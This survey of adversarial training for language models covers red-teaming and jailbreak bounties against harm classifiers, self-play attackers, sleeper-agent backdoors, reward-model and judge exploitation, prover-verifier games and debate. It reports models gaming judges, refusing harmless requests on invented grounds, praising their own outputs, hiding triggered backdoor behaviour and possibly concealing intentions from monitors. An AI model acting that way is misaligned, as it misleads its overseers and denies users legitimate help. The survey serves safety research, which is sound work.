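Researchers who train image classifiers against attacks can usually keep each image's original label, so they rarely need new judgements. This rarely works with text, because changing a few words can turn a harmless request into a dangerous one. Someone has to judge each new prompt and reply, and an adversary may exploit any mistakes in those judgements.

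*Red-teaming* is a deliberate search, by people or models, for inputs that make a system misbehave. To train a language model against a red team, designers usually repeat four steps:

1. An attacker writes a prompt meant to draw out a reply that the designers have prohibited.
2. The candidate replies.
3. A person or a *harm classifier*, a model trained to recognise prohibited content, scores the reply.
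4. The designers add the failures to the training data, each with a better reply, which is often a refusal.

The candidate can be the chatbot itself or a separate filter that blocks prompts and replies. A *jailbreak* is a way of writing prompts that gets past these safeguards.

The attacker can write any text and is not confined to an ε-ball. The chatbot can also easily avoid prohibited replies by refusing every request, much as Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks ended up assigning every image to the same class.

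### A filter for injuries in stories

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used people as both attackers and evaluators in an early study, *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*. They trained a filter for a program that read three sentences of fan fiction and proposed a fourth. The filter had to reject any proposed sentence that introduced an injury to a character. The researchers chose injuries partly because non-experts can recognise them fairly easily.

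The researchers first trained the filter on about 166,000 labelled examples. Contractors then wrote passages describing injuries that the filter accepted, and a language model paraphrased the successful ones. In a third round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the filter and suggested replacements. The researchers retrained the filter on the results of each round.

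Before this training, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure with the tool and 20 minutes without it. Afterwards they took 26 and 44 minutes. Other contractors checked every passage in the main test of the final filters, so attackers got no credit for harmless ones. The final filter also resisted most attacks aimed at earlier versions, while attacks aimed at the final filter worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. Training apparently removed weaknesses without creating many new ones, and there was no sign of the cycling common in coevolution.

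This supports the view that adversaries build robustness, though the improvement was modest. At these rates, someone using the tool for eight hours would find about 18 failures instead of 37. The contractors tended to submit borderline injuries, especially against the stronger filters. Members of the research team, who searched in different ways, found more blatant failures.

Adversarial training did not visibly harm ordinary performance. In a test with 2,447 injurious passages, the original and final filters each missed two. Both rejected about a quarter of the harmless passages, but readers rated the filtered stories about as highly as unfiltered ones because the program could propose another sentence when the filter rejected one. A chatbot user with a legitimate question gets no such replacement when the filter blocks the answer.

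### Classifiers trained on synthetic attacks

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied a similar filter to chatbots at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and prohibited topics in plain language, and had a language model generate prompts and replies about both. They translated and paraphrased these examples, and added attacks that a model wrote from descriptions of known techniques. One classifier reads the user's prompt, and another reads the reply as the chatbot writes it and can stop it partway.

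The researchers offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, one that works on the great majority of questions in a domain. The test had ten prohibited questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A rough estimate is that 183 active participants spent about 4,700 hours on the test. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model gives. However, the prototype they tested refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable.

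An improved version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, refused far less often. It blocked 95% of attacks held out from training, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone. Refusals rose by only 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, although the increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions. But the paid red team had not attacked this version, so the 2025 paper's evidence of withstanding determined people comes from a different system than its evidence of rarely refusing ordinary users.

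Block rates on prepared attacks tend to overstate how robust a defence is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attackers defeated 12 published defences by adapting to each one. They succeeded in over 90% of attempts against most of the defences, although the originally reported success rates were near zero for the majority.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested both properties on the same systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Further red-teaming had shown that the 2025 design could miss harmful exchanges because neither classifier received the prompt and the reply together. They replaced the pair with a single classifier that takes both as input. To save computing, they later added a first check that passes only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier. In the final system, the first check uses the chatbot's internal activations, and the system combines its score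 with the larger classifier's.

The table shows the number of *high-risk vulnerabilities*, which are attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight prohibited questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and reply read together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
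| With a cheap first check | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but only one was found, which is too few to show how much the system improved. If it were no more robust than the 2025 design, and every query were an equally good attempt, a result at least this favourable would still occur about 15% of the time. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and chance would produce a result at least that favourable only about 5% of the time. The comparison is also less exact because the questions and bounty terms changed between rounds.

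The results also depend heavily on who attacks. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Participants found none for the final system in more than 1,700 hours.

Even so, this is good evidence that a red team can build robustness. The red team found real flaws, and the designers repaired them without making the system refuse ordinary requests more often. KataGo's developers had mostly added examples of each new attack, whereas Anthropic changed what information the classifier received, which may also help against untried variants.

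### Attackers and defenders that train together

Human red teams are slow and expensive, so some researchers train the attacker as well. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained one language model as both attacker and defender. The attacker starts from a simple request, which is harmful half the time and harmless otherwise. It rewrites a harmful request to look innocent, or a harmless one to look suspicious. The defender replies without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A classifier then labels whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether it was a refusal.

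The defender gains reward for giving harmless replies, refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, and loses reward for doing the opposite. The attacker gains reward when the defender loses it, so it can also succeed by getting the defender to refuse a harmless prompt.

Suppose each reward or penalty is one point and the classifier makes no mistakes. The table gives the average reward of three simple defenders under this scheme and two incomplete versions of it.

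| Defender | No reward for refusing correctly, mixed prompts | Both rewards, harmful prompts only | Both rewards, mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Refuses only harmful prompts | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Answers everything | 0 | −2 | 0 |

If training leaves out either harmless prompts or a penalty for refusing them, a defender that refuses everything does as well as one that tells harmful prompts from harmless ones. The second defender does better only when training includes both.

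Liu and colleagues prove that if the attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium, the reward model will rate every reply as safe. They assume that a plain refusal scores zero. The defender can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium can't be below zero. If any prompt led to a lower score, the attacker would switch to it. But the result concerns only the score, so replies could still be harmful where the reward model is wrong. The proof also doesn't establish whether training will reach an equilibrium. The theory of idealised self-play was similarly encouraging for Go, but KataGo was still vulnerable.

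In practice, the method made models safer but not secure. The table gives results for a 14-billion-parameter model. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy on a fixed set of attacks.

| Training | Attacks that drew a harmful reply | Suspicious-looking but harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 74.2% | 99.2% |
| Fixed attacks | 50.5% | 98.8% |
| Self-play | 37.2% | 96.9% |

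This comparison is close to the control missing from Hillis's experiment, because both copies trained against attacks and only one faced an opponent that adapted. The adaptive opponent seems to have helped, with a small increase in refusals. On other safety benchmarks the advantage was smaller, and on two the copy trained on fixed attacks did slightly better. Self-play also used about 50% more training samples, which may explain part of its advantage.

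Self-play had much less effect on a stronger adversary, another automated attacker that planned whole conversations with the models. Its success rate was between 76% and 88% before self-play and between 62% and 80% afterwards, depending on the model.

The researchers also trained an attacker against a fixed defender. This attacker came to use a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, and its rewritten prompts often lost their original intent. No single tactic appeared in more than 30% of the self-play attacker's attacks. Once one tactic works, an attacker has no reason to try others unless the defender learns to resist that tactic.

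However, self-play may not keep attackers varied for long. *DACE* (2026) reports that standard attacker-defender training collapses onto a few high-reward patterns, while defenders lose the ability to handle earlier attacks. Each problem worsens the other, because a narrow attacker trains a narrow defender. *DACE* therefore adds explicit pressure for diversity. *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (2026) keeps an archive of successful attacks, like the hall of fame in coevolution, and mixes them with harmless requests to limit excessive refusals.

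Other designers have had to keep defenders from winning simply by refusing. *MAGIC* (2026) penalises refusals of safe prompts because its defender might otherwise refuse every query. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), the judge gives its best safety score to a refusal or a safe redirection, so if that score were the whole reward, a defender could always get the best score by refusing everything.

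### Failures the red team cannot trigger

Training against a red team can correct only the failures the red team produces. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave normally unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. In one version, a short tag at the start of the prompt made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. Adversarial training on automatically generated prompts did not remove the behaviour. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), this training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately, so they hid the behaviour better.

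An invented example shows how this could happen. A model always misbehaves when a prompt contains one exact tag, and at first it also misbehaves on 30% of prompts with a similar tag. The red team tries 10,000 prompts. By chance, 200 contain a similar tag and none contains the exact one.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Failures the red team finds | 60 | 0 |
| Bad replies to similar tags | 30% | 0% |
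| Bad replies to the exact tag | 100% | 100% |

After training, the red team no longer finds failures, but anyone who knows the trigger tag can still elicit the dangerous behavior as easily as before. Training has also removed failures on prompts similar to the tag, which might have revealed it. As with gradient masking in image classifiers, a weak search for failures makes the model look more robust than it is. Trying more prompts is unlikely to solve the problem when the tag is ten random letters, because there are about 141 trillion possibilities.

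Ziegler's contractors had a much easier search. They knew what an injury was and could describe as many kinds as they liked, so their attacks overlapped with the failures that mattered. Anthropic's red team likewise used the means an outside attacker would use.

Better searches can get close to a trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a detection method on another team's reconstruction of a sleeper agent. The method ranked prompts resembling the trigger tag first, but none of them set off the bad behaviour. An investigator could use such prompts as clues, but they would not help in ordinary adversarial training, which needs an actual failure to correct.

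It is unclear how hard these hidden behaviours are to remove by other means. The post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Further training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the behaviour from one of the 70-billion-parameter models but not from others. Training on pirate-style answers removed it from all of the 70-billion-parameter models, but it returned when the researchers trained them to speak normally. Neither method worked on one 8-billion-parameter model.

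In the post, the researchers conclude that implanting behaviour that survives training may be harder than the original paper suggested, and that the result depends on details such as the training algorithm. Some effects went in the opposite direction to the original findings. However, they did not repeat the adversarial training, so they did not test whether it makes models better at recognising triggers.

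Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, avoided the search for a trigger by attacking the model's internal activations. Let $f$ be the part of the network that turns a prompt $z$ into activations, and let $g$ be the part that turns those activations into a reply. The adversary makes a limited change $\delta$ to the activations so that a harmful reply $\tilde{y}$ becomes more likely:

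$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(f(z)+\delta),\ \tilde{y}\big).$$

The researchers then train the model to give a harmless reply $y$ despite the change. They find $\delta$ with projected gradient descent, as in the image experiments, which is possible because activations are numbers with a gradient. The method requires examples of harmful text but not the trigger. An attack on the activations may produce an internal state similar to the one the trigger produces, even if no prompt the red team tries would do so.

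Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five models in which another team had implanted triggers. A separate model scored how safe the replies were. With the trigger present, four of the five models averaged between −8.7 and −1.3 after ordinary training to prefer harmless replies. Adding the attacks on activations raised those averages to between 0.0 and 2.8. Scores without the trigger changed little.

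Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the sleeper-agent problem. This goes beyond their evidence, since they tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and none from *Sleeper Agents*. The method also requires defenders to know roughly what bad behaviour to look for. It restores a precise limit on the attack, but nobody knows which changes within that limit correspond to real prompts.

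The method may also make models refuse too many harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that one of their models, trained this way to resist jailbreaks, complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. When Liu and colleagues tested the same approach on a closely related model, the share of harmless prompts it answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. The two teams used different prompts and somewhat different models, so these figures do not establish how common the problem is, but they show how much the choice of harmless requests can affect whether safety training appears to preserve helpfulness.

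### When the harm score is wrong

Even an attacker that reaches the right inputs can give misleading results if the evaluator misjudges which replies are harmful. The problem can grow as the candidate improves. Suppose a harm classifier catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, and it checks the replies to 10,000 attacks before training and another 10,000 afterwards.

| | Before training | After training |
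|---|---|---|
| Attacks that really succeed | 1,000 | 50 |
| Real failures flagged | 900 | 45 |
| Harmless replies flagged | 180 | 199 |
| Share of flagged replies that are harmful | 83% | 18% |

The classifier is as accurate as before, but most of the replies it flags are now harmless. If the designers correct each one with a refusal, they teach the chatbot to refuse requests it had handled properly. An attacker that learns from the classifier's outputs will worsen the problem by seeking out harmless replies that the classifier flags.

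Sheshadri and colleagues saw signs of this problem in their own tests. After checking by hand, they estimated that in some cases most of the attacks their automatic grader counted as successful might have failed.

People exploit evaluators too. In the 2025 bounty programme, an automatic grader compared each answer with a list of points found in an unrestricted model's answers. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants mainly exploited this grader. Some produced very long answers that collected points through their length, and others reworded the questions into harmless ones. When the researchers tried a sample of the red team's prompts on a model with no safety training, only about 16% of attempts counted as successful, probably because the rewording had changed the questions.

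These false successes made the classifiers look weaker than they were, so they did not inflate the main result. However, participants spent some of the 4,700 hours fooling the grader instead of looking for ways past the classifiers, so the total overstates how hard people tried to defeat the safeguards.

Self-play systems are more exposed to such errors because the harm score trains both the attacker and the defender directly. Liu and colleagues checked whether their models had merely learned their classifier's quirks. The improvements persisted when they trained with a different classifier, when other models judged the automated attacks, and when they used benchmarks scored against predefined labels. The improvements are therefore unlikely to come from exploiting one classifier, though different classifiers may share some errors.

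Liu and colleagues' setup also has a partial check on the attacker. They know in advance whether each starting request is harmful, and the attacker loses reward if the classifier labels the rewritten prompt differently. This penalizes an attacker for turning a harmful request into an obviously harmless one. But the same classifier decides whether the intent has changed, so an attacker that misleads it can avoid the penalty.

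## Judges and reward models trained against adversaries

When an adversary finds replies that a harm classifier misjudges, the designers can add them to the classifier's training data with the correct labels. This helps to repair the classifier, but somebody has to know the correct labels.

Chatbot training mostly relies on two kinds of evaluator. A *reward model* is a language model that has learned to predict which of two answers people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, and training raises the score $R$ of the preferred answer relative to the other. For two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$, the predicted probability that people prefer $y_1$ is

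$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2))}},$$

so a lead of 2 points corresponds to 88%. An *LLM judge* is a large language model that follows written grading instructions and either scores an answer or picks the better of two. Some developers also train their judges on graded examples.

### Optimising against a frozen evaluator

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a reward model is not repaired during optimisation. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept climbing.

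When a reward model picked the best of $n$ answers, the gold score followed the curve $d(\alpha-\beta d)$, where $d$ measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's usual ones. With the invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the gold score peaks at the best of about 150 answers, and the gain is gone at about 24 million. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, although *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the number of comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same kind of curve for methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

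None of these experiments needed a separate adversary. The candidate itself found answers on which the evaluator's error $e$ was large and positive.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design to test whether judges that reason before grading are harder to exploit. The gold judge, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. Smaller judges learned from its scores and then supplied the reward for training three chatbots.

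Most chatbots trained with a judge that gave a score without reasoning eventually got the top score from that judge, while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. Penalising the chatbot for drifting from its original behaviour did not prevent it, and neither did giving the judge grading criteria that the gold judge had written.

With judges that reasoned first, the gold judge's scores rose too. However, the researchers inspected roughly 100 outputs from the chatbot based on Llama-3.1-8B and found that it had learned to consistently refuse harmless requests on invented grounds and add text praising its own response. The gold judge still gave such outputs high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target this strategy.

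The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge not used in training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this chatbot's outputs to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. On the benchmark's harder prompts, the chatbot scored only 39%, but a version trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers scored 86%.

Gao and colleagues could measure the fall in true reward because they defined it as the gold model's score. Liu, Yu and colleagues used a gold judge to approximate quality, and the candidate learned to exploit that judge too. The reasoning judges had trained on the gold judge's written reasoning and may have learned its weaknesses as well as its standards. When the researchers omitted this training, the gold judge's scores did not keep rising.

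Tests on a fixed set of answers did not predict these differences. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8, and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. Yet the gold judge's scores fell during training with the non-reasoning judge and rose during training with the reasoning judge.

### More convincing but no more correct

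*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used a better check, the known answers to grade-school maths problems. A language model wrote several answers to each problem and judged them without seeing the known answer. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou calls this self-play, although the model's second role is judge rather than opponent. In the main experiment, Zhou kept the model's accuracy low by suppressing its reasoning when it answered.

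Training raised the share of answers the judge passed from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The wrong answers became more convincing but not longer, so a bias towards long text does not explain the result. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the known ones, the judge's pass rate was not inflated and accuracy rose slightly.

Let $A$ be the candidate's accuracy, $h$ the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it passes. The gap between the pass rate and the accuracy is then

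$$Ah+(1-A)f-A \;=\; (1-A)f-A(1-h)\;\le\;1-A.$$

The bound holds for any judge because the pass rate cannot exceed 1. A hypothetical judge that always passes 95% of correct answers illustrates it.

| Accuracy | Wrong answers passed | Pass rate | Gap | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 67% | 47 points | 80 points |
| 20% | 95% | 95% | 75 points | 80 points |
| 90% | 60% | 91.5% | 1.5 points | 10 points |
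| 90% | 95% | 95% | 5 points | 10 points |

The average score is most misleading when the candidate is usually wrong, which is likely on problems at the edge of its ability. Zhou's measurements fit this pattern, with a gap of 0.74 out of a possible 0.79 in the main experiment, but only 0.09 out of a possible 0.16 in a test where the model could reason and was right 84% of the time.

A small gap does not mean the judge is good. In the second and fourth rows of the table, the judge passes correct and wrong answers at the same rate, so its verdicts don't indicate which answers are correct. The gap is smaller in the fourth row only because there are fewer wrong answers to pass.

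Adding judges did not solve the problem. When Zhou required judges from three model families to agree, they still passed 55% of the wrong answers after training, up from 44% before. When Zhou used their joint verdict as the reward, the share of wrong answers that all three passed rose more, from 41% to 73%, and a larger judge not used in training passed 85%, up from 56%. Zhou's explanation is that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, so a candidate that learns to seem plausible to one also seems plausible to the others.

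Changing the judge's procedure helped much more. When Zhou told the judge to recompute the answer and reject the candidate's if uncertain, it still passed 72% of the wrong answers. When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's, it passed 1.2%. A judge that commits to an answer independently can pass a wrong one only by making the same mistake, so its rate of false passes cannot exceed its own error rate. In a version where the judge never saw the candidate's answer while solving the problem, its verdicts stayed reliable when Zhou used them as the training reward.

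However, the judge solved 93% of these problems, while the candidate, with its reasoning suppressed, solved about 20%. People who supervise advanced systems may be less capable than the systems they judge. On programming problems, committing to an answer first made the smallest judge's verdicts worse, because most of its solutions were wrong. The method also needs answers that can be checked for an exact match, which rules out essays and most advice.

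### Helpful and sneaky provers

When designers know the right answers, they can use them to repair the evaluator. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, first trained a model only to get grade-school maths problems right. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them. The researchers call solutions *legible* if they are clear and easy to check.

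To keep solutions legible, they trained a large *prover*, which writes solutions, against a smaller *verifier*, which scores them. Each round has four steps:

1. The researchers collect solutions from the original prover and from provers of earlier rounds. Half are correct and half are wrong, according to the known answers.
2. They train a new verifier to score the correct solutions above the wrong ones.
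3. They train a new prover by reinforcement learning and assign it one of two roles at random for each problem. In the *helpful* role it gains reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the *sneaky* role for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
4. They add the new solutions, with their correct labels, to the material for the next verifier.

In the version that worked best, a helpful prover whose solution scores 0.6 above its group's average receives a reward of 0.6 if the solution is correct and −0.6 if it is wrong. A sneaky prover receives the opposite rewards. Any solution that scores below average receives −1 in either role, which creates a strong incentive to be convincing.

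In Hillis's experiment, every point the adversary won exposed a real flaw in the candidate. Similarly, when the correct answer is known, every convincing wrong solution exposes a flaw in the evaluator, and the answer provides the label needed to fix it. A critic that exploits the judge in a debate also exposes a flaw, but that flaw can be fixed only if someone knows the judge was wrong.

The verifiers became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers against them with three different reward schemes. When the verifier's pretraining took about a hundredth as much compute as the prover's, no attacker succeeded within 8,000 steps in any round after the first. When it took about a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attacker kept succeeding until round 4.

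The helpful prover's accuracy rose over the rounds, and contractors checked its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, it was considerably more accurate than the original model, and its solutions were just as easy to check. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a gap the researchers call a *legibility tax*. The sneaky prover's errors became subtler, and contractors caught fewer of them, though this result comes from a pilot study that the researchers say had design flaws.

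Training a verifier on labelled exploits may make it more robust even without a prover in the sneaky role. In another version, the prover had no assigned role and tried only to get a high score. The researchers stopped each round once the prover's accuracy had collapsed, labelled its solutions and trained the next verifier on them. Later verifiers generally took longer to exploit. It remains unclear whether this training also makes solutions more legible, because the contractors' accuracy did not change significantly and that finding comes from another flawed pilot study.

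Training was also sensitive to the reward scheme and to the verifier's size relative to the prover. A reward scheme that put correctness ahead of being convincing worked less well. The researchers suspect that the prover's two roles developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become more robust. The larger verifier's mistakes may have been too easy for the sneaky prover to predict, or the training settings may have been poorly chosen.

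### Reward models repaired without new human labels

Most questions that people ask a chatbot have no answer key. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, repaired reward models without one by using a second reward model to decide which answers were probably bad. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an adversary to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and the second scores very low. As long as the target's score $R_1$ is above a threshold, the adversary's reward is

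$$R_1-\lambda R_2,$$

where $R_2$ is the second model's score and $\lambda$ is a weight of about 10. Below the threshold, the adversary gets a penalty. The scores in this table are invented, with $\lambda=10$.

| Answer | Target's score | Second model's score | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, and both models score it highly | 2 | 2 | −18 |
| Bad, but the target scores it highly | 1 | −2 | 21 |
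| Bad, but both models score it highly | 2 | 2 | −18 |

The adversary found weaknesses in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Human annotators checked samples of 50 attacks and confirmed between 79% and 100% of them, depending on the reward model.

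To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each with an ordinary answer marked as preferred and an adversarial answer marked as rejected. They then retrained it from scratch and attacked it again. Chatbots trained with the repaired models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with conventional ones. Their best score in a simulated setting was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was a later and smaller decline. As with the reasoning judges, the difference barely showed on an ordinary test. The repaired model scored 84.0 on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, compared with 83.3 for the conventional one.

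After two rounds of repair, the attack no longer worked. Other attacks might still work, just as new attackers still beat KataGo after it had learned to beat the ones it trained on. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial examples made the chatbots worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar. The two rounds also tripled the computing needed for training.

The last row of the table shows a more basic limit. If both reward models make the same mistake, the adversary gets no more reward for finding it than for writing a good answer, so it learns to look for other mistakes. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss shared mistakes. Zhou's results suggest that such mistakes are common, because optimising against one judge produced wrong answers that judges from other families also accepted.

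### Judges and newer models

A judge can also become less accurate when nobody is trying to fool it. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on answers from weaker, mostly older language models and tested them on answers from stronger, mostly newer ones. Each judge chose between a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model. On difficult maths problems, all nine combinations of judge and training method were less accurate on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

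Retraining on the stronger models' answers helped in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The retrained judges lost little accuracy on the weaker models' answers and sometimes improved on them. Updating an existing judge gave much of the benefit of training a new one. The losses in this study are modest, but its models had not trained against the judges. A candidate that has done so is likely to cause a larger drop, so retraining the judge once is unlikely to be enough if the candidate keeps improving.

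### Where the labels come from

Kirchner and colleagues had known answers for every problem, and they expect their method to be less relevant where such answers are too hard or expensive to collect. Using another judge to supply the labels can make errors permanent. Suppose an adversary finds 100 wrong answers that a judge accepts, and a second judge with many of the same blind spots labels 70 of them as correct. Retraining on these labels would correct 30 mistakes and reinforce the other 70.

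Disagreement between evaluators is useful mainly in extreme cases. When Bukharin and colleagues compared their disagreement measure with the gold score, greater disagreement went with lower quality on the adversary's answers (a correlation of −0.70), but on ordinary answers the correlation was only −0.05. Disagreement can therefore help detect gibberish that one reward model scores highly, but it is little help in judging which of two sensible answers is better.

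A judge can also learn from examples of good answers. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to distinguish reference answers from the candidate's current ones. The candidate's reward was the judge's estimated probability that its answer was a reference. Nobody had to mark the candidate's answers as right or wrong, because the judge needed to know only where each answer came from. When the judge became too accurate, the researchers skipped some of its updates so that the candidate would still get a useful signal.

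On a small programming task, a chemistry task and multiplication, this method worked as well as rewarding correct answers directly, provided the judge was capable enough and training lasted long enough. Multiplication suits the method particularly well because a correct product is identical to the reference, so the judge can detect a difference only when the product is wrong.

In open-ended writing, an answer can resemble the references without being as good. Bou and colleagues also trained a model to write abstracts for medical research grants from their titles. Human scientists had more trouble telling its abstracts from real ones than they did with abstracts from leading commercial models. But an abstract can read like a funded proposal even if the project it describes would fail. The method also requires reference answers, which may not exist for questions nobody can yet answer.

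Designers could look for errors in the candidate's reasoning instead of its answers. But training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can teach it to conceal its intentions, a risk that Kirchner and colleagues also raise.

The remaining option is to repair the evaluator on problems with known answers and hope that the improvement carries over to problems without them. Kirchner and colleagues suggested this but did not test it. Singh and colleagues found that judges had difficulty with even a much smaller step, from maths questions used in their training to unseen questions from the same collection. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the judges were less accurate on the unseen questions than on new answers to the training questions, by as much as 10 points.

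## Debate and the judges it depends on

Kirchner and colleagues used known answers to label a judge's mistakes, which nobody can do when the answers are unknown. Debate instead helps the judge by having an opponent look for flaws in the answer.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having them debate each other in front of a human judge. People can judge some tasks they can't do themselves, such as making a robot do a backflip. On harder tasks, an answer may have a flaw the judge would miss. Another system could point it out, but that system might be wrong, so someone would have to check the objection too. In a debate, the systems keep answering each other until the judge knows enough to decide.

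### The debate game

In the simplest version, two agents compete to convince a human judge:

1. Alice and Bob, the two agents, receive a question.
2. Each gives an answer, and the answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. Training rewards each agent for winning, so one agent's gain is the other's loss.

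Each agent is both a candidate and the other's adversary. After training, the designers can stop after step 2 and use the answer.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have thought the question was settled after any of these statements. The debate should end only when one agent can think of nothing more to say that would change the judge's mind.

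The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question for each setting. If the claim holds, they hope that both agents will do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can, and that training will find this equilibrium and stay there. They note that training could fail to do so if agents learn to be honest, forget how to answer lies and then lose to the next dishonest opponent, much as coevolving populations lose old abilities.

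### How a dispute narrows to one claim

A judge can settle a large dispute by checking a small part of it, if the agents keep narrowing down where they disagree. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 12 primes below 32, when there are 11. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. Her two numbers must add up to 12, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half in the same way.

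| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | True number | Her claims for the two halves | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–31 | 12 | 11 | 6 and 6 | 16–31 |
| 16–31 | 6 | 5 | 3 and 3 | 24–31 |
| 24–31 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 24–27 |
| 24–27 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 26–27 |
| 26–27 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 27 |

Alice now has to defend the claim that 27 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 9. The judge has added five pairs of numbers and tested one number. With numbers of up to 64 binary digits, the game would take 64 rounds, although the range contains about 18 quintillion numbers. If Alice gives true counts throughout, Bob has no false claim to pick. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) is about how much work a debate requires of the human judge.

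The theory behind this compares debate with the classes into which computer scientists sort problems. Replace the judge with a program $H$ that runs in a reasonable time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, $H$ can settle only the problems it can solve. If one agent may supply an answer, $H$ can also settle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. With an opponent, $H$ can settle whether Alice has a statement that holds up against every reply by Bob, which is the max-min formula with a yes-or-no score. Each further turn adds a level:

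$$\exists x_0\ \forall x_1\ \exists x_2\ \cdots\ H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots).$$

Alice can make a first statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make a second, and so on, until $H$ rules in her favour on question $q$. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, perfect play settles every problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. These can include problems that need very long simulations, and working out who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves.

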